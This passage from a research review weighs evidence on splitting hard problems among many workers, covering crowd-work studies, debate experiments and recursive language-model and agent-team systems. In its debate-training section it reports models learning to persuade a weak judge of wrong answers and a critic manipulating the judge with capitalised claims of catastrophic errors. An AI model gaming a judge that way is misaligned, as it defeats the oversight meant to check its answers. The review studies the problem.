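Other recent experiments use a simpler form of debate, in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three pairs, judges scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher at telling right answers from wrong ones when they heard a critic than when they heard only the proposer. The score gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

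Debate made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. With only five pairs, this explanation is plausible but not established. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference for any pair, so these experiments provide no evidence that following a disagreement down to smaller claims helps.

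Rebuttals may matter more when models train against a judge and learn its weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. When the judge was even weaker, letting the model answer the critic made up for the judge's weakness.

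The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In a summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that it wrote in capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic mistakes. In early trials without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate and the other model's accuracy collapsed. Limiting criticisms to 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

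## Evidence from crowd work, firms and joint mathematics

Researchers had been splitting intellectual work among strangers for years before Ought tried it. On Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where employers pay for small tasks, the most common payment in February 2010 was three cents. Most of the work consisted of simple, unrelated tasks, such as labelling a picture. An employer who wants an article or a program from such workers has to split the job, pass results from one worker to the next and deal with mistakes. The same problems arise in a tree of people working in short sessions.

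### Articles written by strangers

Aniket Kittur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a system called CrowdForge and used it to produce five articles about New York City. For each article, one worker wrote an outline with headings such as "Getting around". For each heading, several other workers each found one fact and gave its source, and another worker turned the facts into a paragraph. The software then joined the paragraphs. On average, an article took 36 tasks and cost $3.26.

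The researchers also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Other workers then rated every article out of 5. The group articles averaged 4.01, the individual ones 3.75 and the Simple English Wikipedia article on the city 3.95. The difference between groups and individuals is borderline significant (p = 0.05). The group articles also varied less in quality, although one had a bad outline that made everything after it worse.

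This is closer to a test of the second standard than anything in Relay or Mosaic, because a group cost about as much as an individual. But the researchers matched pay, not working time. Individuals received a flat $3.05, which gave them a good reason to stop early, and their articles were only 60% as long as the groups' articles. Splitting the work produced better results for the same money, but one of those people might have written a better article with unlimited time and a reason to use it.

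The same doubt applies to a table comparing cars for a suburban family. A crowd filled it in for $3.70 over 54 tasks. The researchers couldn't get anyone to do the whole table alone, even for more money, but most people could probably make one in an afternoon if they wanted to.

CrowdForge also tested whether merging several people's work improves it. Twenty workers each wrote an outline for an article about an oil spill. Twenty others each received three of these outlines and combined the best parts without adding anything new. When other workers compared a merged outline with an original one, they preferred the merged one 61% of the time. The best merged outline won 90% of its comparisons, and the best original won 74%. Voting can't produce this improvement because it only picks one of the existing outlines. But merging requires someone to read all the versions, and a person working in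 a short session can read three outlines but not three books.

In their hardest trial, the researchers tried to turn a *Science* paper into a newspaper article. The paper was about how other people's choices affect which songs become popular. Reading it and picking out the main point was too much for one small task, so workers who wrote the opening paragraph received only the abstract. Seven of the first ten found the main point, that social influence helps decide which songs succeed. None of the openings or descriptions mentioned another important finding, that it is very hard to predict which songs will become popular. The paper's author said many professional reporters had missed it too.

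The abstract made this task much easier. The people who wrote the paper understood all of it and had already reduced it to a paragraph, and two professional journalists had helped the researchers decide which parts a science article needs. The workers could write from a fragment because people who knew the whole subject had chosen it.

A later system from Carnegie Mellon, the Knowledge Accelerator, tried to do without such a person. According to Spice's *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (2016), workers collected information from the web on 11 questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. A machine-learning program sorted what they found and structured each article. Each article cost about $100. *Crowd Augmented Cognition*, from Neuroscience News, reports that workers earned $1 for five to ten minutes, so $100 would pay for roughly 8 to 17 hours of work in sessions about as long as those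 in Relay.

Paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparable web pages, including the top five Google results and some pages by well-known experts. Only travel sites were rated about as highly as the articles. The workers were compiling advice that other people, including experts, had already published, which weakens the result as evidence of success by the third standard. An article that combines the best tips from ten pages can be more useful than any of the ten, even if its writers couldn't have worked out any of the tips themselves. The reviewers were also crowd workers, and they judged how useful an article seemed without trying its advice.

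A program is harder to split up than an article because changing one part can break another. *Microtask Programming* (2014), by Thomas LaToza and colleagues, describes a system that gives each worker a small job, such as writing one function or one test. When someone changes a function, the system creates tasks for the code that depends on it. Twelve workers wrote 480 lines of code and 61 tests in 14.25 hours of work, or about 34 lines an hour. The study showed that the method can produce a working program, but it did not show how long one programmer would have needed.

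### Who decides how to split the work

CrowdForge's workers chose the headings of the New York articles, but the researchers had already decided that every article would consist of headings, facts and paragraphs. Crowd work usually operates this way. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), which reviews 107 papers, describes a designer who chooses an objective, such as creativity, and then the steps to achieve it. In HCH, the workers, not a designer, decide how to split each question.

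The Turkomatic system came closer to this by asking workers to divide tasks as well as do them. 1cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a set of study notes on the research, reports that workers had trouble planning without supervision. Planning went better when workers were more knowledgeable, and when the person requesting the work could edit it along the way. Without that person's help, the notes explain, workers had only a limited idea of what was wanted.

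Some workers arrived after a job had gone wrong and tried to repair it. Others emailed the researchers to suggest a better way of dividing the task, according to 1cademy (2021). A worker in a strict tree can only complain in her answer, and the person who asked the question then has to recognise that the complaint is right.

Mistakes can also pass the other way, from workers who collect material to those who draw conclusions from it. *Dropping the Baton* (2019) follows such mistakes through a series of small tasks in which 325 crowd workers investigated a fictional terrorist plot. Both the amount and the quality of the material workers received affected their performance. Most crowd systems for this kind of work still need an expert to step in.

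These results are discouraging if you imagine a tree of people hired at random, each splitting unfamiliar questions as they think best. William Saunders argued that HCH is better pictured as a tree of people following a manual. In his example, a research team led by Alice studies how to split questions, tests its methods on people like Bob, a well-meaning worker from Mechanical Turk, and writes the manual for him. Saunders compared Bob to a translator, who can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could write down the translations of all of them.

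Saunders was mainly concerned with safety. He doubted that Bob's good intentions would stop a large tree from handing control to a harmful process. But his distinction also affects what we can learn about ability from crowd studies, because none of these workers had such a manual. CrowdForge did find that one good example, such as another paper's abstract next to a news opening based on it, made a task much clearer than instructions did. Thorough training might help much more.

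A commenter objected that if Bob only applies the manual, Alice's team has to foresee every problem, which Christiano's approach was supposed to make unnecessary. Saunders replied that Bob can still correct some mistakes himself, such as a typo in a question, where a table of prepared answers might fail. Saunders agreed that the team would need procedures for correcting any other kind of error in the reasoning.

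Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine were more pessimistic about planning ahead. For *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), they studied 22 workers in six online teams, each with a fixed plan for a complex web development project. The plans helped the workers coordinate, but often kept them from changing course when they learned something new. They argued that all sufficiently complex work requires such changes, so a fixed plan may never be enough to complete it.

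A tree is more flexible than a fixed plan because the worker at the top can read one answer before choosing the next question. Workers further down are as constrained as they would be under a fixed plan. For example, a worker asked to choose a database for a website may realise that the site doesn't need one. She can report this, but she can't discuss it with the people designing the pages because she doesn't know they exist.

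Bernstein's alternative was the "flash organisation", a temporary company of online specialists with roles, teams and a leader, which can reorganise itself as the work proceeds. In one of the three that Bernstein (2017) describes, a medical resident led the development of an app that lets ambulance crews send patient information ahead to the hospital. Together, the three produced two mobile apps, three web applications and two illustrated card decks, in 639 tasks and 3,261 hours of work.

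The average task took about five hours, thirty times as long as a turn in Relay. Flash organisations therefore show that strangers can do complex work together at short notice, but not that they can do it in short sessions without knowing what the work is for.

### Groups that share the whole problem

Knowing how much groups gain when everyone can see everything would help us judge how much they lose when members can't. Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues measured this gain in *Task Complexity Moderates Group Synergy* (2021). They asked 1,200 people to assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and rules limited who could live where. The researchers could make the task more complex by adding students, rooms and rules while keeping everything else the same.

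Some people worked in groups of three and others alone. On complex versions of the task, a group was as fast as the fastest of three separate individuals and, taking both speed and quality into account, more efficient than the most efficient of them. Groups had no such advantage on simple versions. They also found better solutions than everyone except the highest-scoring individuals.

This is good evidence that discussion can be worth the effort when a problem has many connected parts. But a group of three that finishes as fast as its fastest member still uses three times as much labour, and the best individual's solution was at least as good as the group's. Every member also saw the whole problem. The group might well have lost its advantage if one person had known only the rules about two students and another only what the rooms were worth.

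The first Polymath project was a larger and more ambitious collaboration of this kind. In January 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many mathematicians could solve a problem together online. He hoped they could do it without any one of them having to think very hard, which seems close to factored cognition.

Gowers chose a theorem about strings of digits that all have the same length and use only 1, 2 and 3. A template such as 1x3x produces three of these strings, 1131, 1232 and 1333, when every x is replaced with the same digit. Such a set of three is called a line. The theorem states that if the strings are long enough, any collection containing at least 1% of them (or any other fixed share) includes a complete line. Mathematicians had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods from another field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

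Thirty-seven days after the work began, Gowers announced that the group had probably succeeded. Twenty-seven people had written about 800 mathematical comments totaling 170,000 words. The comments averaged about 210 words, so many were probably short enough to write in a ten-minute session.

Reading the whole Polymath discussion would take almost 12 hours at 240 words a minute, and mathematics takes longer to read than that. Someone with ten minutes would get through less than 2% of it. The contributors had no time limit, so they could follow the discussion for weeks, choose the parts where they had something to add, and think about a problem overnight. They also included some of the best mathematicians in the world, such as the Fields medalists Gowers and Terence Tao. The project shows that expert work can advance through many short messages, but not that people who read only one of those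 messages could have written the next.

MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians answer one another's questions, is a little closer to a tree, because askers have to make their questions understandable to strangers. About 90% of questions receive a solution. But the people who answer have usually studied the subject for years, and they can choose which questions to take, while workers in a tree can't.

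### What people learn from those before them

People can share what they know without working at the same time. *How do humans overcome individual computational limitations by working together?* compares each mind to one node in a vast distributed system, and points out that humans depend far more than other animals on skills and knowledge passed down by others. People can use some of that knowledge successfully even though nobody understands why it works.

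In *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues asked participants to move weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Participants worked in chains of five. Each person had a few attempts and could see settings the previous person had tried, with the resulting speeds. The wheels became faster along the chain, but participants' understanding of what made them faster did not improve.

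In other chains, people also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. This had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. A wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the centre and how evenly they are balanced, but most people's theories covered only one of these factors. People who inherited such a theory experimented less with the other factor.

So a chain of people who each have little time can do better than its first member, even if none of them could explain why. This supports the idea that trees could be capable, but it doesn't support Christiano's reason for using people, which was that their judgment would guide every step. It also suggests that workers should sometimes pass on results without an explanation, since a bad explanation can keep the next person from finding something better.

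Participants in the experiment had a great advantage over workers in most trees because they could see how fast their wheels went on the track. A worker who is asked whether a treaty is fair has no such measurement, so they can't simply keep whatever worked best.

### Do companies show that people split problems badly?

In 2022 Wentworth argued that no new experiments were needed to see that factored cognition would fail, because people who have worked at a company with more than a dozen employees already know that humans are bad at dividing intellectual work. Assembly lines and competitive markets show that some jobs divide well. But he thought people rarely find a clean way to split a problem that nobody has split before, and an alignment plan that relies on factored cognition requires splitting every subproblem that comes up.

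In one of his examples, a business owner who doesn't know the law writes a contract with a lawyer who doesn't know her business. Wentworth expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than the two could together. Businesses have had centuries and plenty of financial incentive to find a way around this problem.

A commenter took the opposite lesson from companies, arguing that groups obviously achieve things individuals can't. Among startups from one well-known programme, the commenter said, almost all that sold for over $100 million had more than 100 employees. Wentworth answered that success leads companies to hire people, rather than the reverse, and that Instagram had only about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also pointed out that 100 people can always match one person by letting one of them do the job. The question for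 factored cognition is whether they can match that person when each of them does only a small part.

Another commenter estimated from a handful of mostly programming projects that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. A hundred people would then produce ten times as much as one person, and a million people a thousand times as much. The overhead, measured as the number of people needed to produce one person's output, would rise from 10 to 1,000, but a larger tree would still do more than a smaller one. This estimate is little more than a guess, and it comes from teams whose members could talk to each other.

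An engineer who had designed laser devices wrote that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. At his last job he often worked on algorithms, laser specifications and customer requirements at once. He wasn't the best person for any of these tasks, but doing all three helped because the best solution to a laser problem is sometimes to change the algorithm. He expected the project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

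Almaatouq's groups and the Polymath project fit his account, since both did well with people who shared the whole problem. The Knowledge Accelerator is a partial exception. Each of its workers saw only a small part, but advice about drains consists mostly of separate tips. A tip about using a plunger stays correct when someone adds one about baking soda, whereas the engineer's laser and algorithm depend on each other.

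### Shared goals and free labour

Wei Dai doubted that companies were a fair comparison. Workers in HCH share one goal and their labour is free, and neither is true of employees. Nearly all of economists' explanations for how firms are organised and why they waste effort depend on people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the waste in these models would disappear.

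Wentworth had studied the same theories but concluded instead that the main difficulty was finding out who or what had contributed to a result, which is hard even when nobody is trying to take credit. He had worked at startups where about 20 people basically wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

Another commenter supported him with a story about a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough. They then agreed that everyone could do what they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took. This saved a great deal of arguing. Nobody had been dishonest, but the residents had struggled to work out how much each activity mattered to the person who wanted to do it and how much its risk mattered to everyone else.

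Relay also bears on Dai's point, since its volunteers had no obvious reason to mislead each other and still found it hard to pass on what they knew. Shared goals are therefore not enough on their own, but Dai asked why they wouldn't be enough when combined with unlimited free labour. No study of people can answer this directly, because none has unlimited labour. Even the flash organisations used only 3,261 hours of work, about a third more than Ought's two-level tree of 10,101 sessions would need.

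In another discussion, Wentworth had argued that extra labour might not help, because someone who knows too little about a subject to tell a real expert from an impressive fraud probably also knows too little to choose someone else who can. His opponent thought people in a tree could spend more than 99% of their effort on checking, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising each other, much as scientists do. Wentworth replied that the person at the top still has to know what to check for. Even if a boss explains a whole problem to his staff without splitting it, they may still solve the wrong one.

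The crowd studies give Wentworth some support, because Turkomatic's workers did better when the person who wanted the result could step in. In a tree, that person has only one session. However, more knowledgeable workers also planned better, which suggests that some of the trouble came from the workers' lack of knowledge rather than from the division of labour.

Besides the point that identical workers need training only once, Shah listed several differences between companies and trees of AI models:

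- Workers in a typical bureaucracy don't share its goals, while copies of one well-trained model could simply be trying to do the task. Because they are identical, there should also be less office politics.
- If each worker asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ workers (about 10³⁰), which could use strategies that no human organisation can.
- Outsiders impose rules on large, powerful organisations that small teams can ignore.

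Wentworth thought the point about size counted against Shah's argument, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. This might change at some enormous size, but you could say that about anything. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if groups of short-lived workers already outperform smaller groups and individuals at least slightly. He was fairly confident that small real teams do.

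Almaatouq's experiment partly supports that confidence. As tasks became more complex, its groups gained an advantage over individuals in speed, though not over the best individual in solution quality. The experiment compared groups of three with single people, so it doesn't show how groups of thirty would perform, or groups of 10³⁰. CrowdForge is better evidence of how people work when they don't share the whole problem, but its result depended on a division of labour that the researchers had chosen.

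Both men also imagined a tree of themselves. Shah thought many copies of himself would do much better than one, once they had time to develop a way of working together. Wentworth expected his copies to politely refuse to work as a tree. He thought that if they were left to organise themselves, they would form small teams that met in person, discuss ideas on forums and offer rewards for solving problems. He was suspicious of such exercises, though, because most people probably believe a bureaucracy made of copies of themselves would be better than existing ones.

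### Messages that win because they persuade

Wentworth also worried about a problem that could arise even if nobody was selfish or careless. Someone deep in the tree might ignore their question and answer, "The person at the top urgently needs to know this," followed by an exciting argument. If the argument is persuasive enough, each worker above passes it up. Workers at each level choose among the answers they receive, so the messages that reach the top may be the most persuasive ones in the tree, whether or not they are true. Nobody has to design these messages, unlike the attacks that security amplification is meant to keep out.

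The larger the tree, the more likely a false message of this kind is to reach the final answer. Suppose every worker has ten helpers, one answer in a thousand at the bottom is such a message, and everyone who reads one passes it on. A false message then reaches the final answer about 1% of the time with one level of helpers, 10% with two, 63% with three and more than 99.9% with four.

Now suppose that readers reject some of these messages. If each worker has b helpers, a fraction p of the answers at the bottom are false messages, and each reader passes one on with probability s, the expected number that get through d levels is at most

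p × (b × s)ᵈ.

Adding levels can make a tree safer or more dangerous, depending on how sceptical its workers are. With ten helpers each, b × s is below 1 if readers reject more than 90% of false messages. If they reject 95%, each extra level halves the number that get through, but if they reject only 80%, each extra level doubles the limit.

This assumes that readers decide independently, but copies of one person don't. A very large tree is likely to contain some false message that convinces that person. Careful readers would then reject nearly every false message but accept the ones that matter.

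The film review judges' trust in false claims suggests that people don't naturally reject nine false messages out of ten, although experts had written those claims to be convincing. Online crowds have made similar mistakes without experts misleading them. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users studied photographs to find the bombers and accused innocent people, and the accusations spread far beyond the site. That crowd had no manual and no assigned checkers, so a careful tree might do much better.

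Wentworth didn't expect this kind of selection to cripple a society of copies of himself, because they would be looking out for it, but he wasn't sure. He was more worried about most other people. When a commenter asked about a tree whose workers could run laboratory experiments, Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about it. Derex's wheel is a small example of how experiments help. The next person could place the weights, release the wheel and see how fast it rolled, however convincing the previous person's theory was.

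## Evidence from language models in place of people

Volunteers gave Ought about 50 hours of work for each of its two series of experiments in 2018. Language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Researchers who use them in place of volunteers can run thousands of workers at once and repeat the whole experiment the next day, so they can test much larger trees and chains than Ought could. But today's models have little in common with a person who has ten minutes, so their successes and failures don't necessarily apply to the original hypothesis about people.

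### Early experiments, 2018 to 2023

The first experiments, by Christiano and colleagues in 2018, are now mainly of historical interest. They used toy problems that the researchers already knew how to split. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after up to 64 moves. To find where it is after 40 moves, you can ask where it is after 20, and then where an item that starts there would be after 20 more. The trained model answered in a single step and didn't have to follow these splits. Christiano and colleagues thought this mattered because working on the parts of a problem separately can take far more effort than solving it as a whole.

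EleutherAI, an AI research group, tested whether splitting questions would help GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, with arithmetic it usually got wrong. In one task, GPT-3 worked out expressions such as 2 × (4 − 1 × (2 − 4)), starting with the innermost brackets and writing down each step. In the other, each function depended on several values of the function before it. GPT-3 received separate requests to split a question and to combine the answers.

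| Depth | Nested expressions, in steps | Nested expressions, directly | Branching functions, split up | Branching functions, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Splitting nested expressions into steps made GPT-3 about four times as accurate at depth 1 and about 11 times as accurate at depth 3. Its accuracy still collapsed, because every step had to be right. At depth 3, nearly half of its step-by-step answers were malformed, often because the brackets didn't match. GPT-3 also scored only 21% to 22% on word problems where it first had to work out what to calculate, compared with 20% for guessing.

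*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, tested a more natural task, summarising novels. A program cut each novel into sections short enough for a version of GPT-3, which could take in about 1,500 words at once. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of these summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. It also saw summaries of earlier parts, so its work on each piece wasn't fully independent.

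People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries for single steps, which they could do without reading the book. Each whole-book example would have cost more than 50 times as much to collect. Christiano's plan depends on savings of this kind.

To test the model, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, but the model's summaries were significantly worse on average than those written by people. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single step, because mistakes from every level carried over into the final summary.

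Some of the mistakes resembled those of Ought's film review judges. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. Wu and colleagues also worried about books in which love or resentment builds through many small details. Each detail may be too minor to appear in a chapter summary, so the theme never reaches the top of the tree.

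After its experiments with people, Ought worked on splitting science questions into parts for language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes a developer who starts with a very simple split, compares the model's answers with correct ones, finds the step that failed and improves it, for instance by splitting it further. As in most crowd work, a designer outside the tree did the hardest part, deciding how to split the questions, and the model made such choices only occasionally. Most of the gains came from helping the model use long texts better.

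### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with the kind of error that had ruined EleutherAI's attempts at deeper problems. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With D discs this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 discs need at least 1,048,575. In 2025, leading models that wrote out the whole solution were reliable only up to five or six discs.

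Their system, MAKER, uses a fresh call to a language model for each move:

1. The model receives a general strategy, the current positions of the discs and the previous move. It sees nothing else from earlier in the game.
2. It replies with the next move and the positions after that move.
3. The software discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) or has the wrong format.
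4. The software collects replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other answer.
5. It passes the winning positions to the next call.

Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another. The right answer is then the first to get k votes ahead with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If one reply in 1,000 is wrong, a lead of two votes gives the system only a 35% chance of getting every move right. A lead of three raises this to 99.9%, and most steps need only three replies to reach that lead. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

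The voting works because the steps are small. If each call had to supply 10,000 moves, only about one reply in 22,000 would be completely right, so the software would almost never find two matching correct replies. Splitting the task more finely therefore makes reliable work cheaper, whereas in Relay and Mosaic splitting made people's work slower.

The difference probably comes from how much the next worker needs to know. In the Towers of Hanoi, the positions of 20 discs fit into a line or two, and the next worker needs to know nothing else about what came before. A Relay player might have to take in far more.

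Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the definition of a step in advance. Each call followed a known rule, much as Elkins did when he taught Affable to evaluate expressions, and a short computer program could also have solved the puzzle. They chose such a task to test how well models carry out a plan separately from how well they think of one. The result is strong evidence that voting can keep a very long chain free of errors, but not that models or people can find suitable steps for a problem nobody has split before.

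Shared mistakes were less of a problem than they might have been. When the model attempted 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, it got no step wrong both times. But a few steps in the full puzzle were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted replies helped, since about 10% of the replies longer than 700 tokens were wrong. Without this filter, the first two replies to a step would both have been wrong much more often than if mistakes were independent.

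Meyerson and colleagues describe a preliminary version of a more general system, in which some models proposed ways to split a task in two and others voted on the proposals. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers. That is a small step towards automatic splitting, because schoolchildren already learn a way to split multiplication.

### Models that call other models

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model choose how to split its task. They focused on texts too long for a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-5's window holds 272,000 tokens, or about 200,000 words, and some of the test inputs had 11 million tokens. The window limits a model much as a session limits a person, who reads about 2,400 words in ten minutes.

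The software stores the long text outside the model's context window and gives the model only a few facts about it, such as its length and how it begins. The model writes code to search the text, open parts of it or send parts to other models. It can store their answers without reading them. These stored texts work like the pointers in strong HCH.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design in which a model working on a subproblem sees only the text for that subproblem. It returns only its answer to the level above, as in one of Ought's workspaces. The framework also covers other ways to work within a limited context window, such as showing the model the most recent text, retrieving relevant passages or condensing what came before.

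Zhang and colleagues tested several depths. At depth 0, the model could run code but had no helpers. At depth 1 it could call helpers, and at greater depths the helpers could call helpers of their own. The table gives the scores out of 100 with GPT-5 at the top and the weaker GPT-5 mini as the helper:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
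| Research using 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Classifying entries and combining the results | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the research task because the documents didn't fit in its context window. Storing them outside the window and letting the model search them solved most of that problem, and adding helpers improved the result little. The coding agent OpenCode, which also lacks the recursive design, scored slightly higher, at 94, when it kept the documents in a file.

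Helpers made much more difference to the last two tasks, where almost every entry matters. For example, counting how many of several thousand questions ask about a place requires understanding each one, so searching for the word "place" won't work. The model can give each helper a few questions and add up the answers with code. It is easy to see why splitting helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 50 tasks of the first kind and 20 of the second.

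More levels could also make things worse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of a different model, Qwen3-Coder, the score on questions about code fell from 66 at depth 0 to 44 at depth 3. The model often made mistakes in its code, and helpers that wrote their own code added more. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports similar problems with deeper recursion in DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The models made unnecessary calls, which led to badly formatted answers, long delays and enormous amounts of text.

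Another test shows how much depends on who chooses the splits. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems made up of connected parts. They compared the model alone with a version that could run code and call helpers, and with a third version that also received hints about how to divide the problem. The scores are percentages solved:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With code and helpers | With hints as well |
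|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

In mathematics and computer science, access to code and helpers made the model much worse until the researchers told it how to divide the problem. This supports Harth's view that choosing the right questions is a large part of thinking. In chess and logic, the model did well without such hints, but much of that gain may have come from running code. Zhang and colleagues give no scores on this test for a version with code but no helpers.

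Models can learn to split tasks better, though. In another experiment, showing GPT-5 examples of how to split a task greatly improved its results, even when the examples came from an unrelated task. Training a small model on 1,000 successful examples from other subjects raised its scores by a median of 28%. This fits Shah's point that copies need training only once, and here the training needed few examples and carried over to new tasks.

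### Where teams beat a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with lone agents that had the same tools and instructions, and the same maximum number of steps in total. Relay and Mosaic lacked this kind of comparison. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, and uses the result to choose the next one.

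There were four kinds of team. In the simplest, agents worked separately and the software joined their results without comparing them. In the others, agents debated with one another, worked under a coordinator, or did both. With nine models and six sets of tasks, this made 260 combinations. The table shows how the average scores of the best and worst kinds of team differed from those of a lone agent, as a percentage of the lone agent's score:

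| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration and similar tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing problems in software | −2% | −15% |
| Making items in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Teams did best at financial analysis, where the average score rose from 35% for lone agents to 63% for teams with a coordinator. One agent could read company filings while another looked for news about a merger, and neither had to wait for the other. Teams whose agents never communicated still scored 57% higher than a lone agent, so most of the benefit came from searching in several places at once.

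The Minecraft tasks show how splitting work can hurt. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a lone agent looked up the recipe, put the diorite in place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the supplies and a third to make the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up the recipe took only a moment and every agent could already see the supplies. The team used part of its limited budget on messages about them.

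Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a lone agent when the lone agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because lone agents averaged 63% on the office tasks and teams that debated still did slightly better. With only six sets of tasks, it is also hard to tell how much of the teams' disadvantage came from the tasks being easy for one agent and how much from having to do the steps in order. Their statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in results, though it correctly predicted the best kind of team for 87% of the combinations they had set aside to test it.

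They also report error growth factors of 17.2 for agents working separately and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. These factors estimate how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as lone agents.

Coordination added a lot of overhead, but less than in Mosaic, where splitting the work made it take about 12 times as long or more. By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams with a coordinator had an overhead of 285%, so they used nearly four times the resources of a lone agent. The most complicated kind of team used about six times as much. However, the tasks were very different, and Kim's agents kept their own notes throughout a task.

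The results are also some evidence against Wei Dai's suggestion that workers with shared goals and free labour might avoid the problems of human companies. The models had no salaries or careers to protect, but every kind of team still lost on the Minecraft tasks, so shared goals weren't enough. The labour wasn't free, though, because a larger team left each agent with fewer steps.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

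OpenAI came closer to unlimited labour in September 2026, when about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had tried for roughly 90 years to find out whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in broad terms how researchers gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Agents could send messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The researchers also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of them, a similar question about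 fluids without friction.

This success convinced the researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the harder problems. They moved agents to it from other problems and gave those agents the solution to the easier problem. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. After 88 hours one group had a proof. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

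The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents did all this work, each sent an average of 270 messages, or one every 20 minutes, and produced about 13 million tokens. That is around 48,000 tokens, or 36,000 words, per message. A person would need 15 ten-minute sessions to read 36,000 words.

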